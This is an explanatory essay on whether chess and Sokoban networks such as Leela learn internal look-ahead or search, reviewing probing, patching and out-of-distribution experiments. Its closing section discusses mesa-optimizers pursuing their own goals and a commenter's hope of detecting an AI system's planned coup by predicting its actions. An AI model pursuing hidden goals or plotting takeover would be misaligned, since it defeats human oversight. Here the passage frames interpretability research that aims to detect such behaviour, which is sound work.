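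Leela's outputs also conflict about a win in other constructed positions. *Impartial Games* (2022) describes positions in which the result depends on parity, roughly whether an odd or even number of moves remains. In one, a Leela network gave 50.4% to the losing move a2 to a4, while its value output correctly favoured the winning move c3 to c4, with a winning chance of 90.3%. This is a single example chosen to show a weakness, but it supports the point that the network can choose a wrong first move and still have useful information about the right one.

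p.b.'s test is good evidence that Leela doesn't reliably calculate its way through difficult compositions. It doesn't contradict the look-ahead found in Lichess puzzles, because nobody has reported looking for the same mechanisms in the compositions.

### Piece sets missing from the training data

In p.b.'s test, nobody controlled what Leela had seen in training. For *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) trained their own network so that they could leave certain positions out of the training data. The network, which isn't a version of Leela, has about 270 million parameters and 16 layers. It takes the position as input in the form of a string of characters and was trained to predict Stockfish's top move. It chooses among all conceivable moves, including illegal ones.

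Both the design and most of the data came from Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*. From about 528 million positions, Mészáros and colleagues removed those with piece sets that can arise only when a pawn promotes, such as three white queens or two bishops of one side on squares of the same colour. These made up less than half a percent of the data. They then tested the network on sets of about 1,000 positions each:

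| Positions | Legal moves | Agrees with Stockfish's top choice | Within Stockfish's top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary puzzles | 100% | 70.5% | 96.9% |
| Puzzles with unseen piece sets | 99.6% | 67.7% | 92.9% |
| Ordinary game positions | 100% | 56.3% | 94.2% |
| Game positions with too many pieces of one type | 97.2% | 30.5% | 43.1% |
| Game positions with two bishops on one colour | 97.6% | 30.6% | 50.5% |
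| Chess960 starting positions | 96.5% | 22.7% | 88.8% |
| Boards crowded with knights and rooks | 90.2% | 2.0% | 13.8% |

The network does almost as well on puzzles with unseen piece sets as on ordinary ones, so it hasn't just memorised whole positions. The difference was 2.8 percentage points, which could be chance with 1,000 puzzles in each group. The network also found the complete solution in 54.7% of the unusual puzzles and 58.8% of the ordinary ones.

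Solving positions with unusual sets of pieces doesn't require calculation, however. A fork or a pin works the same way when there is a third queen on the board, and the extra queen may have no part in the solution. The network may therefore know the tactics from training even though the piece sets are new. A stricter test would be to remove one type of tactic from the training data and see whether the network could still find it.

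The network chose an illegal move in only four of these puzzles, each time by moving a pinned piece, which exposed its own king to attack. In one case, the queen move it chose would have given checkmate if the queen had been free to leave its line. Most rules of movement concern the moving piece and the squares it crosses, but to respect a pin, a player must also consider what an enemy piece could do after the move. Pins appeared in 342 of the puzzles, so the network usually respects them.

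The knight-and-rook boards were meant to be extreme. Each has the two kings, two to four white rooks and three to fifteen white knights, with White to move. The network's move matches Stockfish's top choice only 2.0% of the time. These positions often have dozens of legal moves, so even the 13.8% match rate for the top ten may not be far above chance.

Mészáros and colleagues conclude that the network can't adapt its strategy to these boards. That is probably true, but the measure exaggerates the failure. White has an enormous advantage and may have many winning moves, but a winning move counts as wrong if it differs from Stockfish's choice. The same problem affects game positions with extra queens. Mészáros and colleagues observe that agreement with the top choice is lower where there are more good moves. Measuring how often the network's move gives up a win or misses a mate in one would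 be more informative.

### Chess960

Chess960, or Fischer random chess, starts with the pieces on each player's back rank shuffled. The rules are otherwise nearly the same, but memorised openings are of little use. Chess960 results are a better measure of how well a network adapts, because playing whole games avoids the problem of positions with several good moves.

Mészáros and colleagues had their network play 500 games of each variant against Stockfish at its five lowest skill levels. It scored 61% in standard chess, coming third of six, and 36% in Chess960, coming fifth. These games began after full-strength Stockfish had already played ten moves for each side, so the first few moves alone can't explain the drop.

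The network did even worse in Horde, where White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing all of them. It scored 15% against a version of Stockfish adapted for chess variants, and came last. It still won 76 of its 250 games as Black, although it had never trained on a game with that goal.

On Lichess, the same network did not seem to play worse in Chess960, where its rating was 1571, compared with 1550 in fast standard chess. Mészáros and colleagues suggest this is because human opponents also depend on familiar openings and patterns, while Stockfish searches the same way in both variants. This is plausible, but the two ratings come from games against different groups of opponents. Humans were the opponents in 57% of the Chess960 games and 14% of the standard ones, and the average Chess960 opponent had a much higher rating.

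Ruoss and colleagues had found a large drop in Chess960 with a smaller network of 9 million parameters. Its Lichess rating against bots was 2054 in standard blitz and 1539 in Chess960. The ratings come from separate pools, so the 515-point difference isn't exact, but it agrees with the tournament result.

Both networks therefore seem to rely heavily on the kinds of positions they trained on. Stockfish's evaluation also reflects ordinary chess, but its search can correct a poor initial evaluation by examining the moves that follow. If the networks look ahead internally, this corrects such errors much less effectively. Neither study examined the networks' internal computations, so the results don't show whether look-ahead is absent or too limited to correct poor evaluations.

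### Does strong play require search?

An older argument for search inside Leela is based on how well it plays rather than on unusual positions. In the post by Jenner and colleagues, Jenner recalls being fairly convinced before the project that any network this strong had to do something like search. Jenner explained to Filan that humans and hand-written programs of similar strength all have to think about future moves.

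Humans and hand-written chess programs need search to play well, partly because they can't store and apply a vast number of patterns. Their need for search is a fair reason to look for it in a network, but the comparison is shaky. A network can learn from far more positions than any person could study, so it may reach the same strength without search.

Ruoss and colleagues tested how far such learning can go. They took 10 million games from Lichess, had Stockfish 16 score every legal move in each position, and trained a transformer of 270 million parameters on about 15 billion of these scores. This produced the DeepMind network whose rating against humans was 2895. Its results in February 2024 were well ahead of AlphaZero's network without search, but behind the engines that search:

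| Player | Search | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, policy only | No | 1620 | 61.0% |
| AlphaZero, value of each legal move | No | 1853 | 82.1% |
| DeepMind's 270-million-parameter network | No | 2299 | 93.5% |
| AlphaZero, 400 simulations | Yes | 2502 | 95.8% |
| Stockfish 16, 0.05 seconds per legal move | Yes | 2706 | 99.1% |

The best network in the table was about 400 points below the engine it had learned from. Ruoss and colleagues thought that larger networks and more data might close this gap.

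To choose a move, the 270-million-parameter network also has to run once for every legal move, because its input is the position and one candidate move. When Ruoss and colleagues trained small networks on equal numbers of examples, the version that named a move directly was about 250 points weaker than the version that scored each move. They attribute this mainly to the training data, because a label with only the best move carries less information than a score. Whatever the cause, the 2895 rating overstates what one forward pass of such a network can do.

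Leela networks soon matched DeepMind's result in chess without search, if they had not already done so. A commenter on *Skepticism About DeepMind’s “Grandmaster-Level” Chess Without Search* disputed the idea that nobody had got further without search, pointing to newer Leela networks. Jenner and colleagues cite a comparison in which the strongest Leela networks solved more tactics puzzles than DeepMind's.

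Results from these networks do not settle whether strong play requires search. Ruoss and colleagues removed the search program around the network, but the network could still have learned some form of search internally. They describe their result as evidence that transformers can approximate complex algorithms, but a network can approximate the moves an algorithm chooses without going through the same steps.

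Ruoss and colleagues compared networks with different numbers of layers but the same number of parameters, because a network that worked through a line step by step might need more layers to look further ahead. Puzzle accuracy rose from 62.3% with two layers to 76.2% with four and 81.3% with eight, but was 80.4% with sixteen. In the first version of their paper, they wrote that accuracy levelled off at around eight layers. In the revised version, they put this point nearer sixteen.

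A commenter on Jenner's post took the plateau as a sign that such networks learn only shallow look-ahead. The plateau is some evidence for this, but with a fixed number of parameters, a deeper network must be narrower, and the lost width could cancel the benefit of the extra layers. The networks were also small and trained on only a tenth of the games. The sharp improvement from two layers to eight shows that good play takes several steps of computation, but those steps may not be look-ahead, since recognising complicated patterns also takes several steps.

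Ruoss and colleagues asked chess players of master strength or above to review the DeepMind network's games. The reviewers found that it often sacrificed material for long-term advantages, and that most of its losses to bots resulted from a single tactical blunder. In one game, it captured a pawn on h3 with a bishop and lost a piece after its opponent moved a pawn to g4. A player who reliably checked the opponent's next move would rarely make that mistake. So a network can be very strong without reliably calculating even a few moves ahead, and its strength alone is a poor guide to how much it looks ahead.

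## Search, look-ahead or pattern recognition

Neither the tests of behaviour nor the experiments inside Leela settle how it chooses its moves. Some of the disagreement comes from treating evidence for one claim as evidence for another. There are at least five claims to keep apart:

| Claim | Most relevant findings | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Leela represents future moves | In selected puzzles, a simple probe finds the 3rd move's target square 92% of the time | Good, although the probe may combine more general facts |
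| These representations affect the choice of move | Disturbing the 3rd move's target square, or cutting its link to the 1st move's, lowers the odds of the right move | Strong for information tied to that square, weaker for the move itself |
| Leela evaluates what the future moves lead to | Blocking what a piece could do after the 3rd move hurts Leela's choice, and L12H12 matters most in mating lines | Suggestive |
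| Leela compares several lines | Disturbing one line's follow-up often favours the other line | Weak, because the final softmax could produce this |
| The procedure works on positions unlike any in training | Leela finds many first moves in composed problems but rarely seems sure of the win | Little, and nobody has tested the internal mechanism there |

Jenner and colleagues claim that Leela represents future moves and uses them, but not that it searches. In a post about the project, Jenner describes how a network could look ahead without searching. It might follow a single promising line and, if that line turned out badly, play a generally safe move without examining where it leads. Jenner strongly suspects that Leela sometimes compares lines, but has only anecdotal evidence.

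A full search would also have to compare the opponent's replies, since a move's value depends on the best reply to it. The puzzles can't show whether the network does this, because the researchers selected puzzles with one obvious reply.

Sandmann and colleagues describe look-ahead as computing the correct solution in forgotten puzzles, which a preference for safe moves then overrides. But 45.6% of these puzzles end in checkmate, and about half of those, roughly 2,000 positions, are mates in two. As they point out, one step of reliable look-ahead should be enough to play the right move in these positions. No safe alternative is better than a forced mate. Leela may have computed the mate but not used it, or it may have represented a rook as strong on a certain square without computing that the game would end there. The patching and ablation tests give similar results in both cases.

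In the newer BT4 network, Lin and colleagues found features in the last layer that are active on every square when the network rates the current position as very good or very bad. Their list, which is not exhaustive, includes no feature for the value of a position later in a line. Finding such a feature and showing that it affects the choice of the first move would be much better evidence of evaluation.

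### The sceptical argument

In the comments on the post by Jenner and colleagues, p.b. argued that a network that only recognises multi-move patterns would give the same experimental results. In the knight puzzle, White sacrifices a knight on g6, a pawn takes it, and a rook mates on h4. The argument goes like this:

1. The sacrifice works only under certain conditions. Black's king must be on h8, a white queen or bishop must cover g8, and a rook or queen must be ready to move to the h-file. Black must also be unable to stop the mate. A black bishop on d2 could drop back to h6 and block the file, and a black knight on g2 would guard h4.
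2. A network that has learned the sacrifice as a pattern must take these conditions into account. Early in training it will sometimes choose the move when it fails, but it gradually learns the exceptions.
3. Some of the conditions concern h4, so this network also needs information about h4 when it decides whether to play the knight to g6.
4. Disturbing the information at h4, or stopping it from reaching g6, would therefore hurt the pattern recogniser too.
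5. The internal tests therefore can't distinguish pattern recognition from look-ahead.

Leela usually solves these puzzles, so it must process the relevant information somehow. p.b.'s question is how the network arrived at that information, which the experiments don't show. Cruz acknowledges the same limit in his own study, saying he can't definitively tell planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

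The argument is convincing up to the last step. Both explanations allow the observed results, but look-ahead makes them more likely. The third move's target square stood out in the patching experiment, which fits the guess that Leela stores future moves on their own squares. A pattern recogniser could store its conditions there too, but it could also store them directly on g6, around the king or across the board.

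The results still favour look-ahead only modestly. Pattern recognition could also make h4 important, since a pattern that depends on whether a rook can give mate on h4 would naturally be computed there. The guess about which squares would matter was also only half right, because source squares had little effect.

### A continuum between patterns and search

Jenner's main reply was that there is no clear boundary between recognising patterns and looking ahead. A network could learn the knight sacrifice for these exact squares, or a slightly more general version that also works in mirror image, with the king on a8 and the b8 square covered. Or it could learn that the h7 pawn doesn't really protect g6, because capturing there opens the h-file. Knowing this would also help when some other piece captures on g6, even without giving check.

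Each version covers more positions than the previous one and depends less on particular squares. Jenner saw no point along the way where pattern recognition stops and look-ahead begins. The extreme case would be a pure tree search with no rules of thumb, whose success depends only on how many moves there are to consider and how deep the solution lies. Jenner doesn't expect to find this in a network and notes that humans don't play this way either.

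Jenner placed Leela somewhere in the middle, mainly because it uses the same attention heads in many different positions. That is good evidence that it hasn't memorised a separate rule for every arrangement of pieces.

It is weaker evidence against p.b.'s view, which doesn't require separate rules. p.b. accepts that the network has general circuits, such as ones that compute whether a piece can reach a certain square. The dispute is about whether the network can combine these circuits in ways it never needed in training.

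### A defence the network has never seen

p.b. imagined training data in which no piece ever blocks the rook's mate on h4. The network might still have a general circuit that works out that a bishop on d2 can reach h6. But a pattern recogniser would never have learned that this matters for the knight sacrifice, so it would give up the knight for nothing. A network that looked ahead would go through the moves, find that the bishop can block the check, and reject the sacrifice.

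Jenner replied that whether a defence counts as unseen is also a matter of degree. If the training data includes a bishop blocking a rook's mate on h4, the network might learn only that case and fail when the rook mates on h3. Or it might handle all rook mates on the h-file, rook mates anywhere, mates by a bishop, or even a rook trapping a queen instead of a king.

p.b. answered that the argument doesn't need a sharp boundary. It needs only one part of the continuum that is clearly pattern recognition and would still produce the observed results. That seems right, and it means the internal tests can't establish where Leela lies on the continuum. But it doesn't show that Leela lies in that part.

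Researchers could test the example directly by training a network on data without any positions in which a bishop refutes a mate by blocking it. They would then compare the probability the network gives the knight sacrifice with a black bishop on d2 and with the bishop on a harmless square. To take Jenner's point into account, they could repeat this with broader gaps in the data, such as all blocks by any piece. They could then measure how far the network generalises instead of settling the question by definition. Mészáros and colleagues came closest to this experiment when they left unusual piece sets out of their training data.

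### Removing a motif from mate prediction

p.b. also proposed a thought experiment. Imagine a network with two outputs, one for the best move and one for whether the position contains a forced mate. Researchers pick one tactical motif and remove it from the training data for the mate output, but keep it in the data for the move output. The network then still knows which moves to play, but has never learned that they lead to mate.

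If the network looks ahead, it can follow the moves it already predicts, notice that the final position is checkmate, and report a forced mate. If it recognises patterns, it has never seen this one paired with a forced mate, so it should miss it. The two participants expected different results:

| Motif removed | p.b. | Jenner |
|---|---|---|
| A very narrow one | Few or no mates found | The network probably finds them |
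| A broad one, such as all back-rank mates | Few or no mates found | Much less sure, but success is plausible if the two outputs share most of the network |

(In a back-rank mate, a rook or queen mates a king on its own first rank, usually because the king's own pawns block its escape.)

This is the clearest difference in their predictions, but the experiment might not settle the dispute. Jenner expected success to depend on how much computation the outputs share, and in Leela they share almost all of it. For the network to choose the knight sacrifice reliably, its shared layers must already have checked that g8 is covered, that the rook can reach h4 and that Black can't block. The mate output could use those results without the network going through any moves, so success would be compatible with pattern recognition.

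Failure would be more informative but not decisive either, because the network might represent the final position even if its mate output never learned to use this information for the missing motif. A harder test would remove the motif from the training data for both outputs, so that the mate output couldn't reuse an answer stored for choosing the move.

p.b. later realised that Leela's policy and value outputs allow a similar test on a real network. This led to the test on composed chess problems, where unusual positions took the place of the missing motif and the estimated chance of winning took the place of the mate prediction.

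### What helpmates could show

The proposal to train Leela further on helpmates, where both sides cooperate, has a similar problem. p.b. expected patterns for beating an opponent to be useless in helpmates.

Leela has attention heads that follow the moves of the pieces, and it has learned to recognize checkmates. Both would help it solve helpmates, in which the two sides cooperate to checkmate one king, even if it never looks ahead. But what it has learned about replies could hinder it, because it trained on games in which the opponent resists.

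Comparing Leela with an untrained network therefore wouldn't separate the two views. It would be more useful to train three copies of Leela on helpmates: one intact, one with the links from future moves to present ones cut throughout training, and one with equally large damage elsewhere. If the copy without those links learned much more slowly than the one damaged elsewhere, the look-ahead mechanism would probably be useful beyond ordinary chess. This would be evidence of a reusable component, but not necessarily of search.

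### Where the two sides agree

Much of the remaining dispute is about what "look-ahead" should mean. Jenner counts a network as looking ahead if it represents specific future moves and uses them. p.b. takes the term to mean going through the positions that would arise and examining them, which should work even for combinations the network has never seen.

p.b. compared this with human play. Calculating takes effort, and players do it by changing the position in their heads one move at a time. But people also recognise multi-move patterns at a glance. p.b. would play the knight sacrifice instantly in a blitz game, after checking the conditions but without calculating. By this standard, the main example in the research doesn't require look-ahead even from a person.

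In a later exchange, p.b. suggested that there must be a turning point between pattern recognition and search. A pattern recogniser improves by storing more knowledge, while a search procedure needs much less. If training pushed a network from pattern recognition to search, the network should eventually discard much of its stored knowledge in favour of an algorithm. This happens in some small networks trained on toy tasks, which first memorise examples and later find a general rule, a change known as grokking. p.b. doesn't think it happens in Leela.

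Jenner doesn't see why there should be a single turning point, since a network stores less as soon as it becomes more general than a look-up table. But if there is one, Jenner would also put Leela below it, and expects most of Leela's parameters to store knowledge and patterns. Jenner considers Leela far from both ends of a scale from a look-up table to brute-force search, and finds it hard to be more precise.

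Neither of them believes that Leela runs a clean search algorithm. p.b. conceded that a network that keeps generalising might, in the limit, end up learning to search, but very much doubted that human calculation arises this way.

### What a single forward pass can hold

Some forms of search are implausible in Leela simply because of its size. With about 30 legal moves per turn, the number of three-move lines is

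$$30^3 = 27{,}000$$

and the number of five-move lines is over 24 million. Leela has 15 layers, which run one after another. If it examined one position per layer, it would get through only half of its possible first moves.

A network doesn't have to work that way, because each layer processes all 64 squares at once. After each layer, Leela holds 64 × 768 = 49,152 numbers. That is fewer than two for each of the 27,000 three-move lines, and the same numbers must also describe the current position. Networks can store several facts in overlapping numbers, and lines can share information, so this isn't a strict limit. But it makes it very unlikely that Leela evaluates every line separately.

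Conventional engines avoid most of this work by skipping lines that can't affect the result. With the moves in the best possible order, an engine needs to evaluate only

$$30^2 + 30 - 1 = 929$$

of the 27,000 final positions. However, each skipped line depends on results the engine already has, so it must do much of the work in sequence. The full Leela engine has the same constraint. A search of 800 positions takes up to 800 forward passes, or 12,000 layers of computation, and earlier results determine where it looks next. One forward pass has only 15 layers, however difficult the position.

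None of this excludes a narrow search. Suppose Leela considered four first moves, two replies to each and two follow-ups to each reply. That would make 16 lines, leaving about 3,000 numbers for each, as many as Leela stores on four squares. A commenter on the post suggested looking for a beam search, a similar method in which the network keeps a few promising lines and extends them in parallel.

Leela also has enough layers to follow one forced line. Twelve layers come before L12H12, which allows four layers per move for a three-move line and a little over two for a five-move line. The network could also skip the obvious moves or work from both ends of the line. This limit on layers rules out broad and long sequential searches, but not looking ahead along one line or comparing a few lines.

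Leela's fixed layers do make a general procedure harder to learn, because each layer has its own weights. A routine for making a move and examining the result would have to be learned separately in every layer that uses it. The same commenter asked whether a network that reused its weights across layers might learn to search more easily.

### Planning in Sokoban networks

Networks that play the puzzle game Sokoban reuse their weights in this way, and the evidence that they plan is much better. In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets on a small grid but can't pull them, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable.

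Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a network with three layers that run three times before every move. It learned by trial and error, without a built-in model of the game. They counted the network as planning only if it formed plans, evaluated them by predicting their consequences, and let them influence its actions.

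The researchers trained probes to predict, for each square, the direction in which the network would next push a box off it. The predicted directions usually formed routes from boxes to targets. The researchers could watch these routes grow forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. In some examples, the network replaced a direct but blocked route with a longer one. When the researchers made the network wait five steps before acting, its plans became more accurate.

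The researchers also deliberately changed the network's plans, using 200 levels with a short and a long path for the player and another 200 with a short and a long route for a box. The network normally chose the short one. They added the directions found by the probes to its internal state, marking the short route as unused and pointing to the start of the long one. When they did this in the last layer, the network solved the level by the long route in 98.8% of attempts for the player's path and 80.6% for the box's. Adding random directions of similar size worked in 27.8% and 4.1% of attempts. The box intervention was less reliable in the first layer, where it worked in 56.2% of attempts.

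Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, went further and read much of the procedure from the weights of a similar network. Parts of the network's internal state record which way a box will move from each square. Small sets of weights extend a route by one square at a time. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values, which travel back along a route and erase its last steps so that another route can replace it.

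The network also has a mechanism for choosing between routes. If a box could go either down or right, the two directions suppress each other until only the slightly stronger one remains active. When the researchers removed the weights connecting the two directions in a level with two equally good routes, both routes stayed active. This shows that the network compares routes internally, which the two-line tests could not establish for Leela.

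The procedure also generalises well beyond the training levels. The network trained only on 10 × 10 boards, but it solved a 40 × 40 level after Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the route-extending weights by 1.4. This is one level and it required an intervention, but a network relying on memorised routes could hardly have solved it.

The comparison shows what is missing for Leela:

| Test | Sokoban networks | Leela |
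|---|---|---|
| Probes beat a suitable baseline | Yes, including probes that see the board directly | Only a network with random weights |
| Researchers can watch a plan form and change | Yes, in many examples | The favoured move changes between layers, but nobody has followed a whole line |
| Changing the plan produces the intended behaviour | Usually | No published result |
| The network chooses between plans internally | Yes, through weights that researchers can remove | Unclear |

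This demanding standard is easier to meet in Sokoban than in chess. Sokoban has no opponent, and a push changes only neighbouring squares, so one small rule can extend a route anywhere on the board. The network also acts many times in each level and can revise its plan as it goes. Leela must choose a move in a single pass, against an opponent, and has to account for pieces such as rooks that can affect squares on the other side of the board.

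A network may not need to reuse weights to plan, though. Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a more ordinary Sokoban network that doesn't run its layers repeatedly. This makes it more plausible that a network like Leela could learn some form of planning, but it isn't evidence that Leela did.

### Learned optimisation and AI safety

Part of the interest in this question comes from AI safety researchers, who worry that a network might learn to pursue its own goals through internal search. *Risks from Learned Optimization* (Hubinger et al., 2019) calls such a network a mesa-optimizer. It defines an optimizer as a system that searches through possible options and scores them by an explicitly represented objective.

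Some safety proposals depend on a general search procedure that represents its goal separately, so that researchers could replace the goal and keep the rest. Jenner thinks it quite unlikely that Leela has such a procedure, though the team didn't look for one. Any search in Leela would probably be specific to chess and full of rules of thumb, and it could work without representing the goal of winning anywhere.

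Taufeeque and colleagues take the opposite position and describe their Sokoban network as a mesa-optimizer, citing its planning procedure and the internal values it uses to rank possible moves. These values differ slightly from the training reward, which subtracts a small amount for every step, because the network prefers shorter routes only insofar as they tend to connect to a target sooner. However, the interventions in both Sokoban studies changed the route and not the goal of getting boxes onto targets, so they don't show that the network has a goal researchers could replace.

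Jenner rated the work on Leela as scientifically successful but only mildly useful for AI safety. Its main aim was to learn how to study complicated algorithms inside networks, and questions about learned search made up only about a fifth of the motivation. Jenner told Filan that the signs of look-ahead in Leela are unusually clean because chess is a simple domain, and that planning in a language model might look quite different.

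Some readers thought this was too modest. One commenter suggested Jenner might be "massively underrating" the approach because it had worked so well that it seemed boring. The commenter who hoped to detect a planned coup by predicting an AI system's future actions thought this could work even if the system has no explicit goal.

Jenner agreed that explicit goals may matter less for safety than the post had implied, but doubted that the present methods could do this. Researchers know exactly what chess moves and positions are, so they know what to look for, whereas a system acting in the real world would be much messier. Jenner added that the results so far wouldn't show whether Leela is really trying to win or pursuing some other objective that usually leads to winning, but was reasonably optimistic that much more work on Leela could.
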